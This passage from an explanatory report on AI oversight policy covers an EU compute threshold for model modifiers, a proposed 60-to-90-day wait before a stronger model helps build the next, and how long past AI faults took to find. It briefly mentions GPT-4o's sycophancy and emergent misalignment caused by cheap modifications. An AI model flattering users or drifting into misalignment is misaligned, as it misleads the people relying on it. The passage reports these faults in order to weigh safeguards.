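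European Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest a simpler threshold for general-purpose models. A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The rule is easy to apply and spares small companies a heavy burden, but it is a poor guide to danger because a modification can cause emergent misalignment with only a tiny fraction of that computing power.

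Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Anthropic already observes a 14-day version internally, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also delayed its next model by six weeks, to January, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

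Past faults give a rough idea of how long a wait should be. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's sycophancy in about three days, and Anthropic withdrew the harmful prompt line in four. But the bug that made Claude Code forget its reasoning lasted 15 days, the routing error lasted 30, and the January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. A two-week wait would have been too short for the last three, and even 90 days would have been too short for the break-in. Most of these faults came to light because many people were using the product. If only the developer's staff can use a model during the wait, they may need to do much more deliberate testing to find as much.
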